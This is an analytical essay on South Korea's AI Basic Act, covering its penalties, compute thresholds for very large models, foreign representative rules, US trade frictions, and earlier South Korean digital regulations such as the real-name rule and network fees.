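The difference disappears for small companies. EU law applies the lower of its two limits to small firms, so a startup with a turnover of 1 billion won would face a maximum fine of 3%, or 30 million won, the same as the South Korean maximum. South Korea's flat fine can therefore hurt a startup about as much as the European one, but would barely affect a large company. This is an odd result, given that the law's critics worry mainly about startups. A fine based on even a low percentage of turnover would be fairer to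 small companies and deter large ones better.

The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service, but defying the order carries the same maximum fine of 30 million won. If the company with 1 trillion won in turnover earned all of it from one service, each day of suspension would cost about 2.7 billion won, some 90 times that fine. On these figures alone, the company would lose less money by ignoring a suspension order and paying the fine.

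Few large companies would behave like that. The ministry could presumably issue another order, and public bodies might stop buying from a company that openly broke the law. A foreign company with little business in South Korea would have less to lose. The orders also follow the Act's division of roles, so the ministry could order A to withdraw its hiring tool but apparently could not order C to stop using it to reject people.

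The Stimson Center recommends that South Korea phase in enforcement and raise the penalties rather than lengthen the grace period. Phasing in enforcement makes sense because a large fine for misjudging whether a product is high-impact would be unfair while specialists still disagree about what the term means. The government could reasonably start with unlabeled realistic fakes, since a missing label is much easier to establish.

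### The government's case for a minimum

The government replies that it meant to regulate as little as possible. The ministry says its rules for high-impact AI are aimed at future risks. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90% of the Act is about promoting AI.

This position is reasonable, because South Korea already punishes sexual deepfakes and election fakes, and its privacy law covers some automated decisions. A heavier Act might have put duties on hundreds of thousands of employers, clinics and shops that had merely bought a tool, with only a handful of officials to supervise them. The ministry can also still investigate serious harm during the grace period. It is usually easier to add duties to a law once officials know where the harm occurs than to remove duties that companies have already paid to meet.

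But although a wish for minimum regulation justifies having few duties, it doesn't justify owing them to the employer (C) when the applicant (D) bears the risk. A light law could require A to protect D and require C to tell D that software scored the application. That might cost companies less than the current law, under which A and B prepare plans to protect a business that can negotiate its own contract. The ministry gave an assurance in January 2026 that no service on the market was high-impact, but this also means that the rules for high-impact services were protecting nobody. The National AI Strategy Council, which is not hostile to industry, has since asked for an amendment that would make the Act protect affected people where it now protects users.

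## Foreign companies, the most powerful models and trade with the United States

Two of the Act's duties fall mainly on foreign companies. Article 32 requires the developers of very large AI systems to manage the risks, and most of those developers are American. Article 36 requires some companies without an office in South Korea to appoint a representative there. Critics feared that Washington would treat such rules as trade barriers and respond with tariffs. South Korea sells the United States more than 100 billion dollars of goods a year, so each extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to at least a billion dollars, about 50,000 times the Act's maximum fine.

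### Three tests for a very large model

Article 32 leaves it to the enforcement decree to say which systems are large enough. The decree sets three tests:

- training the system took at least 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros)
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

A system has to pass all three, as ZDNet Korea pointed out in November 2026. Under the ministry's guidelines, the duty then falls on the company that developed the system, not on one that only resells it. Park links the rule to the declarations governments signed at the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models, but the South Korean rule covers AI systems of any kind, so in principle it could apply to an enormous system that only ran a power grid.

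Only the first test is numerical. Developers can estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter.

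| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above South Korea's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.35 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 500 billion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the South Korean threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters. The smallest model in the table would be subject to extra safety duties in Europe but none under Article 32. It would also have been subject to them in South Korea if the ministry had accepted the Human Rights Commission's request for a threshold of 10²⁵.

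The last row could be the same model after its developer had trained it on another 20 trillion tokens. The Act counts cumulative training, so a model that starts below the threshold can apparently cross it later. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

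### Which models pass

Developers of the largest models rarely publish these figures, so outsiders must estimate them. Park cites March 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. Park calls such figures speculative, but both models would exceed the computing threshold even if the estimates were three times too high.

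Both models came out in 2025, so it is odd that the ministry believed in January 2026 that no model anywhere met the criteria. Officials may have distrusted the estimates, or they may have thought these models failed one of the other tests. Jie, who reported the ministry's belief, gives no reason for it. The risk test leaves officials the most discretion, because almost any general-purpose model could affect many people's safety if misused, and almost any developer could argue that its safeguards make this unlikely.

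Developers have released stronger models since March, so the number above the computing threshold has probably grown. The ministry does not seem to have published a list or said publicly that any model now passes all three tests.

No South Korean model had reached 10²⁶ when Park was writing in early 2026, and none appears to have passed it since. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August Ha Jung-woo of the National AI Strategy Council said the government should review whether its project to build a national foundation model could still narrow the gap with the leading models. A gap in ability doesn't measure training compute, but it gives little reason to think that a Korean developer has caught up.

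In practice, then, Article 32 could apply only to foreign companies in early 2026, and according to the ministry it did not yet apply to them either. An American trade lawyer might call it discriminatory because a rule that is neutral on paper can still affect only foreigners. But California imposes safety duties on many of the same developers. It would be awkward for the US government to call a duty anti-American when American states impose similar ones on American companies, though the Trump administration also objects to state AI laws.

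A South Korean company might also come under Article 32 by modifying a foreign model. Suppose a startup downloaded a model that had taken 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations to train and trained it a little more on Korean medical records. The startup would have done only a tiny share of the training, but the Act's threshold applies to the system's cumulative total. The government could presumably clarify this in its guidelines, preferably before a startup needs an answer.

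### Computing after training

Park thinks the government should reconsider the threshold, because the computing a model uses after training now affects its abilities about as much as the computing used to train it. A developer can let a model work through a problem in many steps before it answers, or have it produce a hundred answers and pick the best, without adding to the training total. A model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations that works on a task for hours could be more capable, and more dangerous, than one trained with 1.35 × 10²⁶ that answers immediately.

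The decree's other two tests do not solve this problem. A system must meet all three, so these two can exempt a huge model that is harmless or out of date, but they cannot bring in a dangerous model that took less computing to train. The government added them partly to avoid regulating too much. It could lower the computing threshold without going back to the Assembly, but the threshold would still apply only to computing used in training.

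Training compute still has some advantages. A developer knows the figure before launch, and it doesn't change from one customer to the next. The compute a model uses to answer varies with the user and the task, so a legal threshold based on it would be hard to apply. A third option is to test what a model can do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something like this in September 2026, with outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability. Yoon Hyun-sung (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'*, compared the proposal with Article 32 and found that the details differ but the underlying concern is similar. Yoon also lists AI agents among the new risks South Korea still has to deal with.

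The heads of several American AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, supported Amodei's call to slow down. They may still dislike South Korea's paperwork, but they would find it hard to argue that a government should not check the most powerful models.

The public doesn't know whether any company has sent its safety results to the ministry. The Act requires developers to submit the results but not to publish them, whereas California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. In November, ZDNet Korea described the South Korean duty in detail but didn't name a company that had complied. If the ministry still believes that no model qualifies, no company has had to file anything yet. The ministry could clarify this by publishing a yearly count of filings, which wouldn't reveal any trade secrets.

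### A representative in South Korea

The rule on domestic representatives reaches further down the market. A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions, which Park takes from the decree:

- total turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about 662 million dollars) in the previous year
- turnover from AI of at least 10 billion won (about 6.6 million dollars) in the previous year
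- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea from October to December of the previous year
- an earlier fine under the Act

The last condition may be narrower than Park's summary suggests. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, mentions only fines for defying an order from the ministry.

The AI threshold is fairly low. A service charging 20 dollars a month would reach it with about 27,500 subscribers for a full year. Neither summary limits the first two thresholds to sales in South Korea. If they count sales everywhere, a large American software company could need a representative even with few South Korean customers.

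Mok expects the rule to cover only a small number of companies and names Google and OpenAI. Both are large enough, but Google has had a South Korean subsidiary for many years and OpenAI opened one in 2025. If a local subsidiary counts as the company's own office, neither would have to appoint a representative. The exporters' guide instead points to firms that serve South Korean users from abroad without a local entity, including sellers of cloud services and business software. The ministry would find these firms harder to reach without a representative.

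Appointing one should not cost a company of this size much. It could hire a law firm in Seoul, and it may already have done something similar to meet a comparable EU rule.

### Two complaints about fairness

Google and OpenAI were already complaining in February 2026 that the rules discouraged innovation or left them unsure how to comply, according to Mok, who does not quote either company. The fullest public record of what American companies wanted comes from BSA, a software lobby whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. Park summarises two of its submissions. In 2021, while the Assembly was considering one of the first bills, BSA asked for clearer definitions and warned against turning ethical principles into legal duties. It returned in October 2025 with comments on the draft decree and guidelines. Apart from opposing compulsory outside certification, it asked the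 government to:

- exempt minor changes from the transparency rules
- simplify reporting and align the factors used to assess risk
- apply the high-impact duties to finished systems and not to the models inside them
- say more clearly which duties belong to developers and which to deployers
- explain how the ministry would use its powers of investigation

BSA's members and South Korean companies mostly have the same complaint about the Act, that it is unclear. South Korean startups also want to know what counts as high-impact and who is responsible for it. The request about models and finished systems would especially help companies like OpenAI and Naver, because customers can use their models in ways the companies never planned.

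There is disagreement about enforcement. Mok reports that local companies expect the law to weigh more heavily on them than on foreign competitors, which South Koreans often call "reverse discrimination". A regulator can easily visit an office in Seoul, but a company in California can dispute jurisdiction or respond slowly. President Lee Jae-myung told lawmakers to listen to the industry's concerns.

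The representative rule partly addresses this fear, but only for companies above the thresholds. A startup in Seoul and a foreign company might both run image generators that fail to label realistic pictures. The ministry can order the startup to correct the problem and fine it if it refuses. If the foreign company has 400,000 daily users in South Korea, AI sales of 5 billion won and total turnover of 200 billion won, it falls below the thresholds and needs no representative. Officials would then have to pursue it abroad over a small fine, and they might well decide not to.

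South Korean companies therefore have less reason to worry about Google, which has staff and customers in the country, than about mid-sized foreign competitors against which regulators cannot easily enforce the law. Lower thresholds would help, but they would also subject more American companies to the rules and give the US government more grounds for complaint. The ministry has so far largely suspended investigations of both domestic and foreign companies, and neither group can show that officials have treated it worse.

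### What Washington complains about

American companies bring their complaints about foreign rules to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements. Industry groups write to it each autumn. NFTC's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025), from a council of American exporters and investors, has about four pages on South Korea, compared with sixteen on the EU and eighteen on India. USTR then reports to the president and Congress by the end of March. The report covers significant barriers to American exports and what the administration is doing about them (USTR, 2026).

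The 2026 report, published on 31 March, was severe on South Korea. Its chapter on the country grew by three pages to ten, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* picks out bills to regulate online platforms, limits on sending location data abroad and network fees, an older South Korean dispute. Together the two articles give these digital complaints:

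| South Korean rule or practice | What the report objects to |
|---|---|
| Platform bills | New rules for large online platforms, many of them American |
| Network fees | Policy on charging foreign content companies for internet traffic |
| Location data | Conditions on exporting it, such as building a data centre in South Korea |
| AI computing | A May 2025 tender for AI chips and cloud services, open only to South Korean companies |
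| Cloud security | A new framework that may require separate physical networks for most public-sector data |
| Encryption | Public bodies must buy network equipment that uses South Korean algorithms |

Neither article mentions the AI Basic Act, though Financial News (2026) adds standards for payment services to the list. If the report objects to the Act somewhere in those ten pages, the objection was not prominent enough for these journalists to notice.

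KEI's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger*, from a Washington institute that studies economic relations between the two countries, supports the same conclusion. Its list of policy news for January to March omits the Act, which took effect that quarter, but includes tariffs, map data, shipbuilding and even a new central bank governor.

The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advises companies in its exporters' guide to deal with AI governance before they enter the market, prepare notices in Korean and document their safeguards. It calls the Act flexible compared with the EU's more prescriptive model and says that South Korea "remains attractive". The guide is hard to read as a protest against the Act, because the agency helps American companies sell abroad and had every reason to mention a trade barrier if it saw one. But the guide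 isn't a formal statement of trade policy.

The report's only complaint about AI concerns state support. In May 2025, the science ministry invited bids to supply high-performance chips and cloud services, and let only South Korean companies take part. This happened before the Act took effect, so the Act didn't cause it. But the episode suggests that Washington may object more to South Korea's support for its AI industry than to the duties in the Act. South Korean critics mostly attack the duties and approve of the support. For an American cloud company, a labelling rule is a small nuisance compared with being shut out of a large government contract.

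### The tariff talks and Seoul's promise

In a joint fact sheet issued with the United States in November 2025 as part of their trade talks, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in laws and policies on digital services. USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) repeated the commitment to Congress on 2 March, as the Asia Business Daily's *USTR: Korea Pledges Not to Discriminate* reported. The pledge names network fees and rules for online platforms as examples, but not AI. It is still broad enough to cover the Act, since a chatbot is a digital service and an American company could call the requirement for a local representative an unnecessary barrier.

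The promise would be difficult to enforce legally. ITIF's *Korea's Regulatory Discrimination Against US Tech Firms Demands a Solution* (2026) points out that it appears only in the fact sheet, not in a binding treaty. The two countries' free trade agreement offers little help. Its electronic commerce chapter guarantees duty-free trade in digital products but provides no way to settle disputes over platform rules or network fees, and its competition chapter offers only consultations. ITIF therefore wants a new mechanism for settling digital disputes. Without one, the United States would have to rely on political pressure or tariffs, which it has used freely.

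In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Trump had no authority to impose many of his earlier tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff, due to expire in July, and looked for a longer-lasting legal basis. One option was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR investigate trade practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. According to KEI, Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, suggested in February that USTR might investigate digital services taxes and other matters in particular countries. On 9 March, the South Korean trade ministry denied that an investigation into the country's digital rules was coming. Two days later, USTR opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that covered South Korea and many other economies, and the next day it opened another into forced labour.

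In April, Greer kept up the pressure on digital rules by telling a congressional committee that he hoped to see "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU so that their rules would not affect American companies (Korea Times, 2026). The EU has a general AI law like South Korea's but Australia does not, so the Act is unlikely to be the reason he named South Korea. Around the same time, fifty members of Congress wrote to the South Korean ambassador to demand an end to what they saw as targeted attacks on American companies, according to ITIF's *Congress Flags Korea’s Discriminatory Digital Policies*.

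Seoul has tried both concessions and persuasion. In late February, it conditionally allowed Google to export detailed map data, ending a long dispute. In July, trade minister Yeo Han-koo spent four days in Washington and met Greer, ten members of Congress and representatives of Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고* that Yeo told the companies South Korea's digital laws did not target any country or firm. Park names platform regulation as a particular American concern and does not mention the AI Basic Act.

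The investigations led to tariff proposals. By early July, USTR had proposed a tariff over forced labour, which Seoul called "unwarranted", according to the Korea Times' *Korea says proposed US forced labor tariff is 'unwarranted,' should be reconsidered* (2026). On 25 November, USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on South Korean goods over excess capacity. Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (2026) reports that the rate could rise to 25% if consultations fail or South Korea does not meet its commitments.

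The report behind that second proposal also leaves the Act alone. Hong Ju-hyung (2026), in *트럼프式 내로남불*, lists what it criticises:

- policies to promote strategic industries
- cheap loans from state banks
- a welcoming or weak response to Chinese investment and imports
- poor protection of foreign workers' labour rights, which lowers manufacturing costs

American industry kept lobbying about digital rules during the autumn. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, an ITIF report (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), calculated that the average competition fine on an American company between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for a South Korean one. Excluding cases about abuse of a dominant position, the American average was three times as high. These averages are weak evidence of bias, because the American companies in such cases are often giants and the South Korean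 ones include much smaller firms. But the 21-fold figure is easy to remember and will probably come up in the next round of talks. CCIA, the technology trade group that commented on the draft decree, wrote to USTR on 2 November about bills still before the National Assembly (CCIA's *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*).

### Whether the feared cost has appeared

The Act does not appear to have harmed South Korea's trade with the United States so far. Less than two weeks after it took effect, Mok predicted that it would "not sit well" with the US government, which wants other countries to adopt American AI and was negotiating with South Korea over tariffs. The prediction was sensible, because the administration is generally hostile to AI regulation. Vice President J.D. Vance had criticised the EU's approach as excessive at a summit in Paris in February 2025. But ten months after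 Mok's prediction, there was no sign of a tariff, an investigation or a formal American protest over the Act.

The trade worry may have influenced the Act before anyone in Washington had to complain, so the lack of a protest does not prove that it was groundless. Park, who took part in the debates, writes that Seoul considered the views of American technology companies carefully because of the military alliance, possible trade disputes and the country's need for access to the best American models. South Korea ended up with small fines, a grace period and voluntary certification. Domestic companies wanted a light law too, so nobody can say how much of this was due to American pressure. If much of it was, people who wanted stronger protection got less of it for the sake of good trade relations.

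South Korea's need for American models gives Washington a second form of leverage besides tariffs. In June 2026 it placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Ha warned in August that such controls could return at any time, according to Nam. Nothing suggests that the June control was related to the Act. But South Korea cannot yet build a comparable model, so its government has to think carefully before it orders an American developer to suspend one.

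The grace period also makes it too early to be confident, because American companies have had little to object to so far. The first order against a large American company would be a much better test, especially if the company could point to South Korean competitors that had done the same thing without receiving one. If South Korea raised its maximum penalty to 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, a company with 100 billion dollars in sales could be fined up to 3 billion dollars, and it would certainly complain to the US government.

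Some stronger rules would carry less trade risk than others. Making employers tell job applicants about hiring software would mostly affect South Korean employers and would be hard to present as an attack on American technology. Raising fines, or lowering the thresholds above which foreign companies must appoint a local representative, would affect American companies directly. South Korea probably has more room to protect applicants and patients than its trade worries suggest, as long as it applies the rules equally to local and foreign companies.

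The threat of a 25% tariff complicates this a little. If the commitments South Korea must meet include the digital pledge in the fact sheet, American negotiators could bring up the Act at any time. But platform and network rules would be more obvious targets. Lawmakers have repeatedly introduced bills on network fees since 2020 without passing any, Financial News reports, and USTR has objected for years. If bills that never passed can cause this much friction, such rules are a greater danger to trade than an AI law that has been in force since January.

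## What happened when South Korea was first before

Network fees are also one of the precedents in Charles Mok's case against the Act. On 3 February 2026, Mok argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that South Korea might regret being first. The argument has three premises:

- A country that regulates first cannot watch how a rule works elsewhere, so it is more likely to miss the unintended consequences.
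- South Korea has rushed into digital regulation several times and paid for it.
- A middle power with a fairly small market takes a bigger risk with such mistakes, especially while world politics is so volatile.

Mok concludes that this history should make South Korea cautious about strict AI rules. Mok does not forecast disaster, and notes that a Stanford University comparison ranked the country fourth of 36 for AI in 2024. *AI law*, a January 2026 commentary in The Korea Herald, draws a milder lesson. It argues that having no law would be worse, but that predictability matters more than being first.

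The first premise is nearly true by definition. The second is easier to test, and Mok's argument requires that going first caused the past harm. A rule can also fail because its drafters designed it badly or wanted to protect a favoured industry, and in those cases waiting for another country to regulate first might not have helped.

### Real names on the internet

From July 2007, South Korea's largest websites had to check South Koreans' identities before letting them post, though people could still post under a nickname. Most sites used outside verification services, such as credit-rating agencies, which matched details like a person's name and resident registration number (the national identity number). Sites had to keep the identity information for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards.

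The Constitutional Court recounted the rule's history in its 2012 judgment, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*. At first the rule covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government revised the decree to cover any kind of site with at least 100,000 daily users. The rule covered 37 sites in 2008 and 153 in 2009.

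Mok dates the rule to 2009 and links it to the suicide of a famous actor after online bullying. This fits the 2009 extension better than the original rule, which the Court traced to incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters had exposed or viciously attacked people. Caragliano, in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, connects the extension to a series of celebrity suicides and reports that a version for election websites dates from 2004. So by 2009 lawmakers had several years of their own experience to consult.

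Studies disagree about whether the rule reduced abuse. The most favourable evidence comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, which compared a big portal's political forum, where people wrote under nicknames, with a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and repeated the count for the previous summer as a check.

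| Forum | 2006 (no law) | 2007 (before and after the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Portal, nicknames | 5.95% → 6.68% | 5.16% → 3.71% |
| Newspaper, real names | 6.88% → 5.17% | 4.66% → 4.71% |

Swearing on the portal fell by more than a quarter after the law, although it had risen over the same weeks a year earlier. But the newspaper's figures for 2006 fell by almost as much without a law, so these shares can change a lot for other reasons. Cho and Kim also followed individual users who had sworn before the law. Among them, occasional posters became less abusive and frequent posters became more abusive, the reverse of the pattern in the totals. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in who was posting.

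Other results are weaker, and the benefit was probably small. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found that insults on another portal fell in replies but not in original posts, and that people wrote less overall. Their data covered only ten days on either side of the law, according to Cho and Kim. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), a study of comments on political news, found that the rule increased hostile comments, whereas a voluntary approach reduced them. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute.

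#### The theft of 2011

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by SK Communications, in a country of about 49 million people. AP reported in *SKorea* (2011) that the stolen data included names, passwords and identity numbers. Mok presents thefts like this as a result of the real-name rule. Cooper, a privacy lawyer writing the following month in *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users*, also thought the rule had made the breach worse. A government ministry had just repeated its support for abolishing the rule when Cooper wrote.

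A site that has to check and store identities has more personal data to lose. But Cho and Kim note that most large South Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before 2007. In 2008, hackers took the names and registration numbers of 18 million people from Auction, an online marketplace, according to The Korea Times' *eBay Korea not responsible for massive data leak in 2008* (2015). The rule then covered portals, user-content sites and news sites, so it is unlikely to explain why a marketplace held those numbers. It also may not have covered much of Cyworld, because the regulator exempted social networks and personal homepages.

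South Korean companies were thus collecting too many identity numbers even without the rule, and the rule reinforced that habit. The Auction theft also came the year before the government extended the rule to many more sites, so officials already had a domestic example of the danger.

#### Why the Court struck it down

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted the aim of reducing abuse, but not the method, and gave several reasons:

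- Police could trace offenders through internet addresses, and victims could have posts removed or sue.
- The text of the law covered people who only read posts, and the regulator had no reliable way to count a site's users.
- Storing identities for so long increased the risk of leaks and misuse.
- The rule discouraged lawful speech and shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.
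- The regulator's own research did not show a significant fall in defamation or insults.
- Users could easily avoid a rule that hardly any other country had.

The last reason is the most relevant to Mok's argument. Google refused to apply the rule to YouTube and instead turned off uploads and comments on the South Korean version. Users got around this by changing their country setting. Caragliano reports that the regulator did not punish Google, while South Korean sites complained that the rule raised their costs and put them at a disadvantage. The Court also mentioned this disadvantage and noted that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan had no such rule.

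South Korea suffered this harm because it was alone in adopting such rules, not because it was first. If a dozen large countries had adopted similar rules in 2008, South Korea would still have been first, but YouTube's users would have had fewer places to go.

Since then, the Court has ruled both ways on identity checks. In January 2021 it struck down the rule requiring them on news sites during election campaigns (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). In 2022 it voted five to four to uphold them on message boards run by public bodies (Choi Seok-jin, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

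The rule did give South Korea some influence abroad. Caragliano reports that supporters of real-name registration in China cited South Korea's experience as a positive example. Beijing's rules for microblogs took effect in March 2012, five months before the Court ended the South Korean rule. If other countries copy the AI Basic Act, they could also copy any mistakes in it.

### Prison for data breaches

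Mok's next precedent is the 2020 amendments to three data laws, under which the people responsible when a company lost personal data could face up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. According to Mok, this discouraged small companies from adopting digital technology, and by 2023 lawmakers had largely replaced the criminal penalties with smaller administrative fines.

The penalties are real but older than Mok suggests. An early text of the Personal Information Protection Act, which the Assembly enacted in 2011, already provided for up to two years in prison, or a fine of 10 million won, for failing to take safety measures (Cyber Policy Portal). Morrison Foerster (2020), a law firm, reported that a Seoul court convicted a company's privacy officer on 6 January 2020 over a 2017 breach. The Assembly passed the amendments three days later. They mostly dealt with other matters,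 such as strengthening the privacy regulator and letting researchers use data without consent once identifying details were removed.

That was the first time an individual was convicted for a company's breach. The court fined the travel agency Hana Tour and its privacy officer 10 million won each, but did not impose the eight-month prison sentence that prosecutors wanted. Small companies may still have feared prison, but Mok offers no evidence that they avoided digital technology because of that fear.

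The 2023 reform removed the criminal penalty for breaches caused by poor protection, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of law firms. It also created new offences for obstructing an investigation. Prison remains possible for other violations, such as refusing to correct or erase someone's data and continuing to use it, according to Prighter's *Article 73*.

The administrative fines can still be large. Asia Economy's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* reports that the new maximum was 3% of a company's total sales, excluding sales unrelated to the violation. A company with 1 trillion won in relevant sales could be fined 30 billion won, 1,500 times the old criminal fine. PIPC's *Amended Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) and its Enforcement Decree Become Effective* (2023) explains that the privacy regulator previously based fines on sales connected with the violation. The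 regulator did give small businesses up to two years to pay in instalments.

Nine days after Mok's article appeared, the Assembly raised the maximum penalty again, to 10% of revenue in the worst cases. These include breaches that affect at least 10 million people and result from intent or gross negligence, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026). South Korea changed course by moving from punishing individuals to punishing companies much more heavily.

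Mok doesn't show that South Korea was the first country to use criminal penalties for poor data security, so this precedent is weak evidence about the effects of going first. The main fault was in the law's design, which put responsibility on an employee who might not control the security budget. Asia Economy describes the reform as a move towards international practice. The more useful lesson for the AI Basic Act is that penalties can grow. The 10% maximum followed a series of large data breaches, and a serious AI accident could similarly lead to an increase in the Act's maximum fine of 30 million won.

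### Network fees

The dispute over network fees began with a rule about carriers, the companies that run the internet's networks. In 2014 South Korea's science ministry revised its standards for how carriers connect their networks, according to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2025). Since 2016, a South Korean carrier that sends traffic to another has had to pay for it. Carriers elsewhere usually exchange traffic without charge. Analysys Mason cites a survey of more than 15 million agreements between networks in 192 countries, which found only 57 with unequal terms, such as one side paying the other.

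The rule applies to carriers, but it also affects companies that supply content. Suppose a video service keeps its servers with carrier A, and many customers of carrier B watch its films. A sends B a lot of traffic and owes B money, so A charges the video service more. The service can avoid this by moving its servers to another country. The films then travel a longer route to South Korean viewers, and the connection may be slower.

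The available evidence on cost and speed supports Mok, but much of it comes from opponents of the fees. *Myths Surrounding Network Usage Fees* (2023), published by the technology trade group CCIA, put the price of carrying traffic in Seoul at eight to ten times that in London or Frankfurt, and found that Seoul's relative costs had risen significantly since 2016. The comparison with Europe proves little by itself, because weak competition among carriers may also keep prices high. *Afterword*, from the South Korean digital rights group Open Net, describes a mobile market that three carriers dominated before the rule began. The increase since 2016 is better evidence against the rule, though other things could have changed in those years.

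Open Net reports that companies such as Facebook and Netflix suspended or degraded some services instead of paying the higher charges. The Internet Society's *South Korea* concludes that services work less well in the country when companies host their content abroad. In an impact brief for the same organisation, Gahnberg and colleagues (2022) found unnecessary costs and bottlenecks, and a risk that a few large providers would become more dominant. Mok sits on the Internet Society's board of trustees and so is not a neutral judge of its findings.

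The carriers disagree, because popular services add to the traffic they have to deliver. One of them, SK Broadband, sued Netflix in 2021 after the series *Squid Game* caused a surge in traffic, according to ITIF's *South Korea’s Network Fees* (2025).

South Korea was the first country to adopt this rule. In 2023 it was still the only one to require such payments, according to *Impact of sender pay rule* (2023) by the Korea University law professor Kyung Sin Park. *South Korea's Sender Pays Policy Is a Threat to the Internet* (2022), an article in The Diplomat by writers from the Internet Society, explains that the payment model came from telephone networks, where it had once been useful. The ministry applied it to the internet, where it fitted badly. That matches Sangchul Park's account of a telecoms regulator extending its methods to one new field after another.

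Mok also calls the rule protectionist, which is a fair description of its effect on the big carriers. Mok's claim that it favours South Korean internet companies is less convincing. The Internet Society warns that the fees could damage the country's own technology firms and startups, and a local startup would probably find it harder than Netflix to move its servers abroad.

Poor design and favouritism towards carriers therefore explain more of the harm than being first does. The AI Basic Act does not clearly favour any industry in the same way. Mok notes that it requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but the Act's other duties apply to South Korean companies too.

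### Payments inside phone apps

Mok leaves out a more recent case in which South Korea moved first and others later did the same. In August 2021 the National Assembly amended its telecoms law to stop large app stores from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system. Park compares this to the unbundling of telecoms services, where a regulator makes a company sell separately what it had sold as a package. Legislators in Arizona had rejected a similar bill that March, and the EU adopted comparable rules in its Digital Markets Act in September 2022.

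Google and Apple complied in a way that changed little. Google announced in November 2021 that it would let developers offer another payment method alongside its own and lower its commission by four percentage points when customers used the alternative. Apple allowed alternative payments in South Korea in June 2022 and charged 26% on them instead of its standard 30%.

On a 10,000 won purchase in a game, a developer on the standard rate pays the store 3,000 won in commission if it uses the store's own payment system. If it uses an alternative, it pays the store 2,600 won and also pays a payment processor. If the processor takes 5%, or 500 won, the total is 3,100 won. The law let developers use alternatives but did not limit the store's commission, so most had little reason to switch.

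Enforcement has not achieved much either. In October 2023 the Korea Communications Commission announced plans to fine Google 47.5 billion won and Apple 20.5 billion won because it believed they were still forcing developers to use particular payment methods. By mid-2025 it had not finalized either fine.

This is the best example of the problem Mok describes. Lawmakers banned one practice, the companies kept most of their income by another route, and Seoul had no earlier law to learn from. But the EU could learn from South Korea's experience, and Apple still responded to the European law with new charges in 2024. The EU has been able to push harder, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The comparison with the EU supports Mok's point about small markets more than the point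 about going first.

The law also did little damage. Developers ended up roughly where they had started, and South Korea can fairly say that a much larger regulator later followed the direction it chose. An early law can simply be weak, as civic groups say the AI Basic Act is.

### How far the comparison holds

Mok chose the three precedents because they went badly, so they don't show how often early regulation fails. In one of them, South Korea probably wasn't first. To support the general claim, Mok would need to compare South Korea's early digital laws with those it passed after other countries had acted, and see which group lawmakers or courts had to undo more often.

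The AI Basic Act also differs from the real-name rule because South Korea took most of it from Europe. Mok's first premise is only half right here, because Seoul could learn from Europe's text and debates but not from its results.

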